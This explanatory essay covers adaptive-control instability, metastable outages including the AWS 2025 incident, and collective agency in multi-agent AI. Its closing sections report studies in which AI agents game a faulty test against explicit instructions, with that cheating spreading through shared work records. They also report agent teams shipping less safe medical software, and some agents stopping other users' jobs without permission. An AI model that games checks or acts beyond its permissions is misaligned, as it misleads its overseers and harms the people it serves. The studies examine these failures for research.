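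The adaptive system did not start the accident. Barshi and colleagues blame the failure to test the motor and the failure of the aircraft's design and ground control to alert Adams to the malfunctions. They conclude that the oscillations would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the adaptive system when he switched to manual control, as the procedure required. NASA (2015) reports that engineers had considered the limit cycle benign when they looked at the control system in isolation.

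Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, rebuilt the plane and its controller in simulation. When they cut the effectiveness of one control surface by 80 percent, the simulated plane drifted off its heading, dived and developed a limit cycle but, unlike Adams's plane, didn't recover from the spin. With a modern adaptive controller, the simulated plane survived the same fault. One of several changes was that the new controller estimated how much of the error came from control surfaces reaching their limits and didn't adapt to that part.

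A pilot in that dive might well have felt that the plane was fighting him. The controller was built to reduce the gap between the commanded and actual motion, but the oscillation widened it. An adaptive controller can therefore be an optimizer by design and still produce an outcome that it isn't optimizing for.

### Drift and bursting

By 1980, researchers had proved that newer adaptive rules were stable, but the proofs assumed that designers knew certain facts about how the machine responds. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) tested what happens without that knowledge by simulating a simple machine with some fast internal behavior that the controller's designer had left out of the model. When the target oscillated about 2.6 times a second, the machine's output lagged half a cycle behind,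 so corrections pushed the wrong way and the system became unstable. At about half that frequency, it settled down.

Their other result is more worrying. With a constant target and a small repeating disturbance, the output also seemed to settle, while one of the controller's settings drifted steadily until the system became unstable.

The setting drifts because the rule multiplies the error by a measured signal and adds up the products. If the same disturbance, a·sin(ωt), appears in both, the product is a²·sin²(ωt). This is never negative and averages a²/2, so the setting keeps moving in one direction. With an amplitude of 0.2 and an adjustment speed of 1, it moves by about 0.02 per second. Halving the amplitude cuts this to 0.005, so the failure still happens but takes four times as long. Rohrs and colleagues likewise found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square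 of the disturbance left in the output.

Nobody notices the drift because many combinations of settings give the same output while conditions are constant. In the simulated machine, one setting multiplies the target and another multiplies the measured output. With a target of 2, settings of 1 and −0.5 hold the output at 2, and so do settings of 21 and −20.5. The second pair reacts 41 times as strongly to any change in the output, which is enough to make the loop unstable.

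Drift can also lead to bursting. The settings drift during a calm period until the loop oscillates violently. The oscillation produces varied data, from which the controller relearns good settings, and the loop stays calm until they drift again. Annaswamy and Fradkov warn about bursting in their history. In an orchestration layer, this could look like software that behaves well for weeks, suddenly misbehaves, and then returns to normal before anyone can investigate. An engineer might suspect deception, but the cycle requires only a setting that data from calm periods can't determine.

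### How engineers made adaptation safer

Annaswamy and Fradkov sort the remedies of the 1980s into two groups. Engineers could give the controller more varied input, or they could change the rule that adjusts its settings.

One such change is a dead zone, a range of small errors that the rule ignores. If the support company's tuner ignored typical errors below 35 messages, it would stop at a gain of 0.3, but it would also ignore small errors it could have fixed. Another change is to keep each setting within fixed bounds. With a ceiling of 0.7, the tuner would end up at a gain slightly worse than the best one, but the loop would remain stable. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used a smooth version of such bounds in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to prove that a class of adaptive systems can tolerate behavior missing from the designer's model. Their proof requires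 that the controller can measure the machine's full state, and nobody can measure a customer's full state.

Varied input helps the controller distinguish good settings from bad ones. But Rohrs and colleagues warn against treating it as a cure, since rapid variation destabilized their system, and the useful variation is mostly slow. In a commentary published with their paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström suggests monitoring the input and switching adaptation off when the input isn't informative. A support company could similarly stop its tuner during quiet weeks, or have the router deliberately send a few messages to a different model.

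Engineers also make the outer loop much slower than the inner one, so that it evaluates each setting after the effects of the last change have died away. The delayed router's swings take about 70 minutes to shrink to a tenth of their size at a gain of 0.5, and more than seven hours at a gain of 0.9. A tuner that adjusted the gain every ten minutes would react to swings caused by its own last change. But separating the timescales isn't enough. The nightly tuner waits long enough at most gains and still ends in instability, because its rule assumes that a higher gain always helps.

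A backup limits the damage when the other remedies fail. Rohrs and colleagues recommend using adaptive controllers only where engineers can guarantee stability, for instance by switching to a fixed controller known to be stable. NASA took a related approach with its large rocket, the Space Launch System. A fixed-gain controller provides the basic control, and an adaptive part strengthens its response when the rocket strays too far and weakens it when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013, NASA flew more than 100 test trajectories with this software on a fighter jet.

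### Overload that sustains itself

Retries can cause a similar problem in computer services. Suppose the strong model can answer 100 messages an hour and receives 70. The company's software resends any message that gets no answer within a few minutes, up to twice. If a brief fault creates a long queue, every message times out and arrives three times, so the model receives 210 messages an hour. The queue keeps growing after the fault ends, and the model uses its capacity to answer copies of messages whose senders have stopped waiting.

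At 70 new messages an hour, this service can either run smoothly or stay overloaded indefinitely. Once overloaded, it recovers on its own only if new traffic falls to 33 messages an hour or fewer, because resending triples the load and the service can process only 100 messages an hour. If an engineer turns off resending, the load drops back to 70 and the queue shrinks by 30 messages an hour.

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this class of failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, after reviewing a decade of experience with very large systems. Metastable failures have caused outages of minutes to hours at large internet companies. They can happen without broken hardware, wrong settings or bugs, and the root cause is often a feature that makes the service more efficient or reliable. Resending is such a feature. It helps when an occasional message is lost and becomes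 harmful only when everything is late.

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) looked for such failures in public incident reports from many organizations. The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) thinks the 2021 paper overstates its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew these problems well, though he otherwise welcomes the work. His objection suggests that much of the theory people need to build orchestration layers already exists. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) use queueing theory and simulation to predict which conditions make a service vulnerable.

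### The AWS outage of October 2025

On October 19 and 20, 2025, automated systems at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, brought down many services for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes a chain of three failures.

The failure began in the software that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other services use. One program writes plans for which addresses to publish, and three independent copies of another program, called Enactors, apply them. Each Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. By the time it reached the main address, another Enactor had applied a much newer plan, and the slow one overwrote it. The faster Enactor then deleted the old plan during routine cleanup. This removed every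 address for the service and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair.

The check was correct when the slow Enactor made it but out of date by the time the Enactor acted on it, much like the delayed router's measurements. But this failure was a race between programs and involved no growing oscillation.

Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but new virtual servers still wouldn't start. The software that manages Amazon's physical machines had lost its leases (temporary rights to control them) on many of the machines. Renewing so many leases at once took so long that the attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. As in a metastable failure, the overload continued after its trigger was gone. It ended only after engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the software.

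The third failure was in the load balancers. New servers entered service before their network settings arrived, so health checks on them alternated between failing and passing. The software removed servers when they failed a check and put them back when they passed. This extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity, much of it healthy. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic failover. The healthy servers returned to service, and the connection errors ended.

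Amazon's planned changes resemble the older remedies. It is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove at a time, and it will slow incoming work according to the length of the queue.

### The obstruction test

Somebody who watched only the load balancers might have concluded that the software was trying to remove healthy servers. The test is to obstruct that outcome, or change its payoff, and see whether the system finds another way to reach it. Amazon's engineers blocked one way when they turned off the failover, and no other component began removing servers instead. Unstable feedback would behave this way, but the result is only modest evidence against a purpose, because the software may not have had another way to remove them.

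Flint's definition of an optimizing system requires only a return to a target after a disturbance, so we can't use it to make this distinction. The overloaded support service will return to overload after an engineer clears part of the queue. A router with a gain of 1.2 and a limited amount of traffic will also return to its cycle from many starting points. Both meet the definition, although neither was working toward a goal.

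Now suppose the support company's difficult customers are leaving while traffic swings between its models. These are the results that an engineer should expect:

| Intervention | Unstable feedback | Optimization toward customers leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the router's split between the models | Swings stop and fewer customers leave | Customers leave by another route, if there is one |
| Reward the system when these customers stay, and let it adapt | Little changes | Fewer customers leave |
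| Lower the gain or shorten the delay | Swings shrink or stop, and fewer customers leave | Customers keep leaving |

Changing the reward would have little effect on unstable feedback, because the delayed router's equation has no reward term. If a tuner had been selecting settings because customers left, it would start selecting different ones after the change. This test is close to the retraining test of Kenton and colleagues, but the engineer also looks for a substitute route.

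The test can mislead in both directions. If the engineer caps the strong model's queue, the surplus messages may overload the cheap model and drive away the same customers. This would look like a second route to the same result, but nothing would have chosen it. Changing the reward helps distinguish the two, because an overflow won't respond to the change.

A system that optimizes for an outcome can also look like mere feedback. It may have only one route, or its parameters may be frozen, so that it can't respond to the new payoff. It may also need time to adapt. A tuner that runs once a night can't find a substitute in an afternoon, and an outer loop that replaces the worst controllers once a month might take half a year. So the engineer has to keep the obstruction in place for several rounds of the slowest loop that could adapt to it.

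## Goals that belong to the whole system

Suppose the support service's feedback is stable and each of its four controllers passes inspection, but customers with difficult billing problems still leave. The engineer can then ask whether treating the whole system as if it aimed to lose those customers predicts what the controllers do together.

Jørgensen and colleagues call a group a collective agent if people can successfully predict its behavior by treating its joint actions as the rational choices of a single agent with a goal. The members don't need a leader or a common objective. A school of fish avoiding a predator might qualify, and so might insects and the flowers they pollinate. Many philosophers require the members of a group agent to have shared intentions, but this definition depends only on behavior.

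### One system, two models

The definition compares two causal models of the same system. The detailed model has a variable for each part's actions and another for the rule that the part follows. The simple model replaces several parts with one agent. The engineer also needs a translation from the detailed model to the simple one, covering both what happens and what someone might change. The simple model is valid if, for every change that the translation covers,

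translation of (the detailed model's outcome after the change) = the simple model's outcome after the translated change

As with a single system, matching the logs is not enough, because the two models might still give different predictions of what would happen if the strong model became cheaper.

The main example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(reward − prediction)², which is highest when its predictions are accurate. Neither part maximizes the reward itself, since the actor would score well if the critic overrated every action, and the critic would score perfectly if it correctly predicted low rewards.

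Suppose an action leads to either a good state, which brings a reward 90 percent of the time, or a bad state, which brings one 20 percent of the time. Action 1 leads to the good state with probability 0.3 and action 2 with probability 0.6. The critic's best predictions are

action 1: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

action 2: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

so the actor picks action 2. If someone changes the environment so that the good state brings a reward only 10 percent of the time, the best predictions become 0.17 and 0.14, and the actor switches to action 1. A single agent that maximized the actual reward would make the same choice both times. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree for every setting of these probabilities.

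This explains why the actor and critic together act as though they had an incentive to influence the state, even though a standard method for finding an agent's incentives suggests that neither has one. Kenton and colleagues had proposed modeling the pair as one agent but gave no argument for doing so.

The result assumes that the critic has already learned the right predictions. The translation also covers changes to the environment and the action, but not to the critic. The one-agent model therefore doesn't predict what would happen if an engineer installed a critic that always rated action 1 higher.

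### The router and its estimator

In a highest-score router, ordinary code serves as the actor and the trained quality estimator serves as the critic. Together they can act like one agent that tries to silence customers cheaply, because the support company records silence as success. Neither part has that goal on its own, since the estimator only forecasts silence and the code only subtracts cost and picks the model with the highest result.

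This goal belongs to the pair of components, but somebody supplied it by deciding that silence counts as success. An engineer could find it by reading the rule for recording outcomes, though not by examining either component alone.

The comparison with the actor-critic proof is exact only under narrow conditions, so for most deployed routers it is an analogy. The critic in the proof predicts correctly for every action, while an estimator that learns from live traffic may stay wrong about models that the router seldom picks. The critic's predictions also change as soon as the environment does, whereas a router with a frozen estimator would keep choosing a model that has deteriorated. Finally, the proof covers a single decision, but a ticket can involve several.

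### A shared goal can still leave two agents

The actor and critic act as one agent without sharing a goal. Jørgensen and colleagues also give an example of two agents that share a goal but don't act as one.

Suppose the router and the scheduler receive the same reward, and each can use either old or new labels for urgent tickets. Each earns 1 point if both use the old labels, 2 if both use the new ones, and nothing if their labels differ. When both use the old labels, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may never switch. A single agent in control of both would always choose the new labels. The one-agent model therefore predicts only that outcome, while the detailed model also allows both to keep using the old labels.

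If each controller instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose the new labels, and the one-agent model is valid. So whether a group forms a collective agent can depend on how its members reason about each other, even when their rewards stay the same.

### When fixed parts can't form an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that some groups can be agents only in the trivial sense in which anything can. This is true of a group if every part follows a policy that stays the same whatever changes elsewhere in the system, and if the simple model keeps all the information on which the group acts. Under these conditions, the group's policy never responds to a change in its circumstances, so the group isn't an agent in any stronger sense.

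The proof takes any two settings of the simple model's environment, each corresponding to a change someone could make in the detailed model. The parts keep the same policies after either change, so the same inputs lead to the same actions with the same probabilities. The single agent in the simple model must then have the same policy in both settings. But a non-trivial agent would have different policies in at least two settings.

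The assumption of fixed policies holds for the support service during the day, when its settings don't change. A frozen router may send easy and hard tickets to different models, but it follows the same rule throughout. At 2 a.m., the tuner adjusts the settings according to what customers did. Over a month, the service's policy therefore responds to its environment, and the theorem no longer applies. Retraining the router would have the same effect. Collective agency is then no longer ruled out, but the service isn't necessarily a collective agent, as the example of the labels shows.

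The assumption about information is easier to overlook. A summary that leaves out details the system uses can make a fixed system look adaptive. Suppose a fixed rule sends billing complaints to the cheap model if the customer has waited more than an hour, but the simple model of the service records only whether the wait was longer than thirty minutes. On a quiet day, 10 percent of those longer waits exceed an hour, and on a busy day 70 percent do. The share of these complaints sent to the cheap model therefore rises from 10 to 70 percent, which looks like a change of policy in the simple model even though the rule is the same.

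Language models complicate both assumptions, because an orchestrator with frozen parameters may still drop a worker after reading a message that the worker invents account numbers. If the engineer treats that message as an input, the orchestrator's policy is still fixed, but the simple model must then include every message that could affect a decision, so it is no longer simple. If she leaves the messages out, they act like changes to the policy. In practice, the theorem gives little assurance about orchestrators built on language models.

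The theorem also requires the simple model to match the detailed one exactly, but most useful descriptions of organizations are only approximate. Every setting of the simple model must also correspond to a possible change in the detailed one. The models describe systems that have settled down, so they don't capture the cycles that can occur while several parts are learning at once.

### Countries as agents

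To test approximate collective agency, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. The one-agent model gives country c the utility

A_c × q_c − B_c × q_c² − D_c × Q²

where q_c is the country's own pollution and Q is the total for all five. Each citizen has a utility of the same form, with different numbers. The researchers weakened citizens' taste for pollution, as taxes or advocacy might, and used a neural network to translate each change into new values for the countries. They then predicted the results of 500 changes that they hadn't used in training. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels that would occur without any change.

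| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, and payments make honesty worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote decides | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the first rule, each country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. That total has the same form as the country's assumed utility, so the one-agent model is exact in theory. Under the last rule, each outcome serves a different citizen's goal. The same citizens can therefore form a unified agent under one rule but not under another. An orchestration layer has a similar role to these rules because it determines how the choices of many models become one result.

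The low error for median voting is weaker evidence than it seems. The neural network sees the changes to all 1,000 citizens and can give each country any value of A_c/B_c. For any pollution levels at all, the values

A_c/B_c = 2 × (q_c + (D_c/B_c) × Q)

reproduce them exactly. A flexible enough network could thus fit any predictable voting rule, whether or not countries behaved like agents under it. A stricter test would let each country's values depend only on its own citizens.

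### Services, super-agents and systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to the habit of picturing advanced AI as the mind of a rational agent. He starts instead from what AI systems do, which is mostly to provide services by performing tasks. These services might eventually automate human tasks thoroughly without one agent directing them all. *Comprehensive AI Services*, an encyclopedia entry on this view, describes agency as an optional capability. Drexler regards agents as one kind of product, "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress."

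The support company shows why this view is appealing. It can buy one service that reads logs and another that drafts refunds, and neither needs a goal about what happens to the company. Drexler's argument is good evidence that useful services need not form an agent together. It doesn't show that they never will, and Jørgensen and colleagues point out that the safety of such a plan depends on preventing unwanted collective agents.

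*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, warns that a group of AI systems might not have the limits that make its members safe. A model may be harmless because it works in a narrow field or has no long-term memory or plans, but other systems combined with it can supply what it lacks. For example, the support service's router handles one reply at a time, but the memory manager carries information from month to month. AI agents can also copy themselves and share information more easily than animals, which might make it easier for them to form a higher-level agent.

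The report calls its discussion of collective goals speculative. Its example of an emergent collective goal comes from a swarm of simple, termite-inspired robots that builds large structures without central coordination. According to the report, there were no known examples of collective agency that involved advanced AI agents or posed an obvious risk.

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues argue in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) that interaction among simple parts can produce agency. They say a system has functional agency if it generates actions toward an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A system can meet all three conditions even if no single part meets all three. In the support service, the router generates actions, the estimator represents their outcomes, and retraining adapts the system.

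This argument supports new abilities better than it supports new goals. Functional agency means autonomy in choosing the means to a given objective, and a router with an estimator may be very good at pursuing the objective its designers chose. Miehling and colleagues' discussion of delegation is more relevant to new goals. If one agent sets a subgoal for another, which sets one for a third, the original request constrains each step less. Suppose each handoff has a 5 percent chance of losing the customer's instruction not to delete anything. The instruction then has a 77 percent chance of surviving five handoffs and a 36 percent chance of surviving twenty. Losing an instruction can do serious damage, but it doesn't give the system a new goal.

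Miehling and colleagues present a position rather than an experiment, and they borrow many of their mechanisms from psychology and neuroscience. They say that emergent abilities appear only if designers provide the properties those abilities depend on.

### Group effects in a guessing game

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behavior as behavior of a whole system that arises through interaction and that nobody can deduce from its components separately. Traffic jams arguably fit this definition, but they have no goals. A group effect appears only when agents interact. A group goal would also have to let an observer predict how the group's behavior changes with its circumstances.

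*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for coordination in a guessing game. Each agent names a number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate or see each other's guesses. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Suppose ten agents each guess 25, and their guesses must add up to 254. The total is too low, so each agent adds 1, and the new total of 260 is too high. If they all go back to 25, they will repeat this forever. They can win only if some of them change their guesses and others don't.

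Riedl ran 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. A third of the groups received plain instructions. In another third, each agent also had a personality and background. The rest had these too, along with an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. One of Riedl's measures of coordination is

I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ over agents I(Xₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where V is the group's total error, X is one agent's guess adjusted for the target, and I is how much one quantity reveals about another. The measure is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the separate guesses do in total. A lamp with two switches shows how a whole can carry extra information. If the lamp is on only when the switches are in different positions, neither switch alone reveals anything about the lamp, but together they determine it.

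The measure was above zero under all three prompts when Riedl pooled the groups, but only about 3.5 percent of groups passed the usual significance test individually, no more than chance would produce. Agents told to think about others took on more distinct roles, and their behavior was more closely related to the group's later error. But success rates didn't differ significantly between the three prompts.

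These results are evidence of a group effect, but Riedl gave every agent the goal of reaching the target, so the division of roles served a goal that each agent already had. Riedl cautions that this kind of coordination is a structural property that also occurs in much simpler systems. To test for a group goal, a researcher could change the target or remove an agent halfway through a game and see whether the others compensated.

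Agents that reason alike can also interfere with each other. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical prompts had to choose between services A and B after learning that A was working again. The study's figures fit a capacity of six jobs at A and two at B. If all nine agents choose A, they complete only six jobs, although eight are possible. If each independently chose A with probability 0.81, they would complete 7.29 on average. Choosing A is a sensible response to the news, but a single agent in charge of all nine jobs would have sent some to B. The waste results from the agents' combined choices, so a model that treats the group as one agent fails to predict it.

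### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited cheating by writing code to get around the test. Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the software had labeled "accepted," compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work.

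Most of these agents used GPT-5.6 Luna. Other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw one. The spread of cheating therefore depends on the model as well as the group.

The label mattered, since the rate fell from 96 to 68 percent when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Many agents still copied rejected cheats, which suggests that they also learned a method from the record. The software that checks and labels work, which is part of the orchestration layer, can thus help turn one violation into many without having a goal of its own.

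Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see six neighbors' work. One agent always cheated, and the software didn't label any work. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Cheating spread from 11 percent of agents to 30 percent in three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 percent.

Contagion explains this without a group goal. If the network had acquired the aim of cheating, the cheating would probably have continued when the agents moved to a new problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat did cheat more on their next problem (70 percent versus 32 percent), but they were continuing the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly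 disappeared. The tendency to cheat seems to have stayed mostly in each agent's own context.

### Safety that nobody takes charge of

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of Claude models sometimes made less safe choices than one copy of the same model. In one task, the models had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

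Nobody could meet both goals. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated no one else, the average cost would be

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

Each team had a manager and eight programmers, and each programmer worked on a separate part of the software. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. With Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, it was about 35 points lower. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that the teams had decided to put money before lives.

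The transcripts suggest another explanation, which Srinivasan and colleagues call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete software, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem if they noticed it. In a statistical model covering all the Claude versions, a single agent's advantage over a team fell from 24 points to 4 after the researchers accounted for these three behaviors.

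Putting one programmer in charge of safety and giving the team a written safety specification brought the results back to the single-agent range. This fits a group effect much better than a group goal. We would expect it if safety had been nobody's job, whereas a team pursuing savings might have found another way to cut treatment. However, the safety lead could edit every file, which left little room for the team to do so.

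The evidence for this explanation is weaker in another task, where agents had to write software that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation. Teams again took less responsibility for the whole, but this consistently explained part of the safety gap only for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview had the largest gap in the sepsis task but the smallest in the news task, so an engineer can't infer how a team will behave from tests of its members or from its behavior on a different task.

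### Separate users, shared resources

The agents in these teams worked for the same employer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studied agents that each served a different user while sharing a limited resource, and compared them with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. In the first two settings below, the scores are percentages of the best possible value. In the clinic, they are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without causing another patient to lose theirs.

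| Setting | Coordinator, Opus 5 | Team, Opus 5 | Coordinator, Sonnet 5 | Team, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Programmers share a queue for releasing code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Patients provide facts over several calls to a clinic | 84.6 | 70.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |

Agents in the teams could message each other, but this didn't make up for the disadvantage of being separate agents. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, while Opus 5 agents never did.

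Some failures were mostly due to timing. In a fourth setting, agents placed a group order or booking that was supposed to honor one user's request. The agent that completed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases the message wasn't yet in its context. A check that stopped agents from ordering before they had read their messages fixed 73 percent of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46 percent for simply rerunning them.

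Paliskara and colleagues gave each agent a different user's goal and gave the group no shared goal, so explaining these losses doesn't require one. The code-release setting also allows a rough check of the one-agent model. A single agent trying to release the most valuable work would put the most valuable changes first. Among pairs of changes that got through, the coordinator released the more valuable one first 97 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 19 to 49 percent for the teams. Maximizing total value therefore describes the teams' behavior poorly, although some other goal might fit better.

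Designers can make such a group act more like one agent. In the computing setting, the researchers added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value. With four or eight users, these teams did better than the coordinator. The lead agent gave the group a common goal, but the researchers had written that goal into its instructions.
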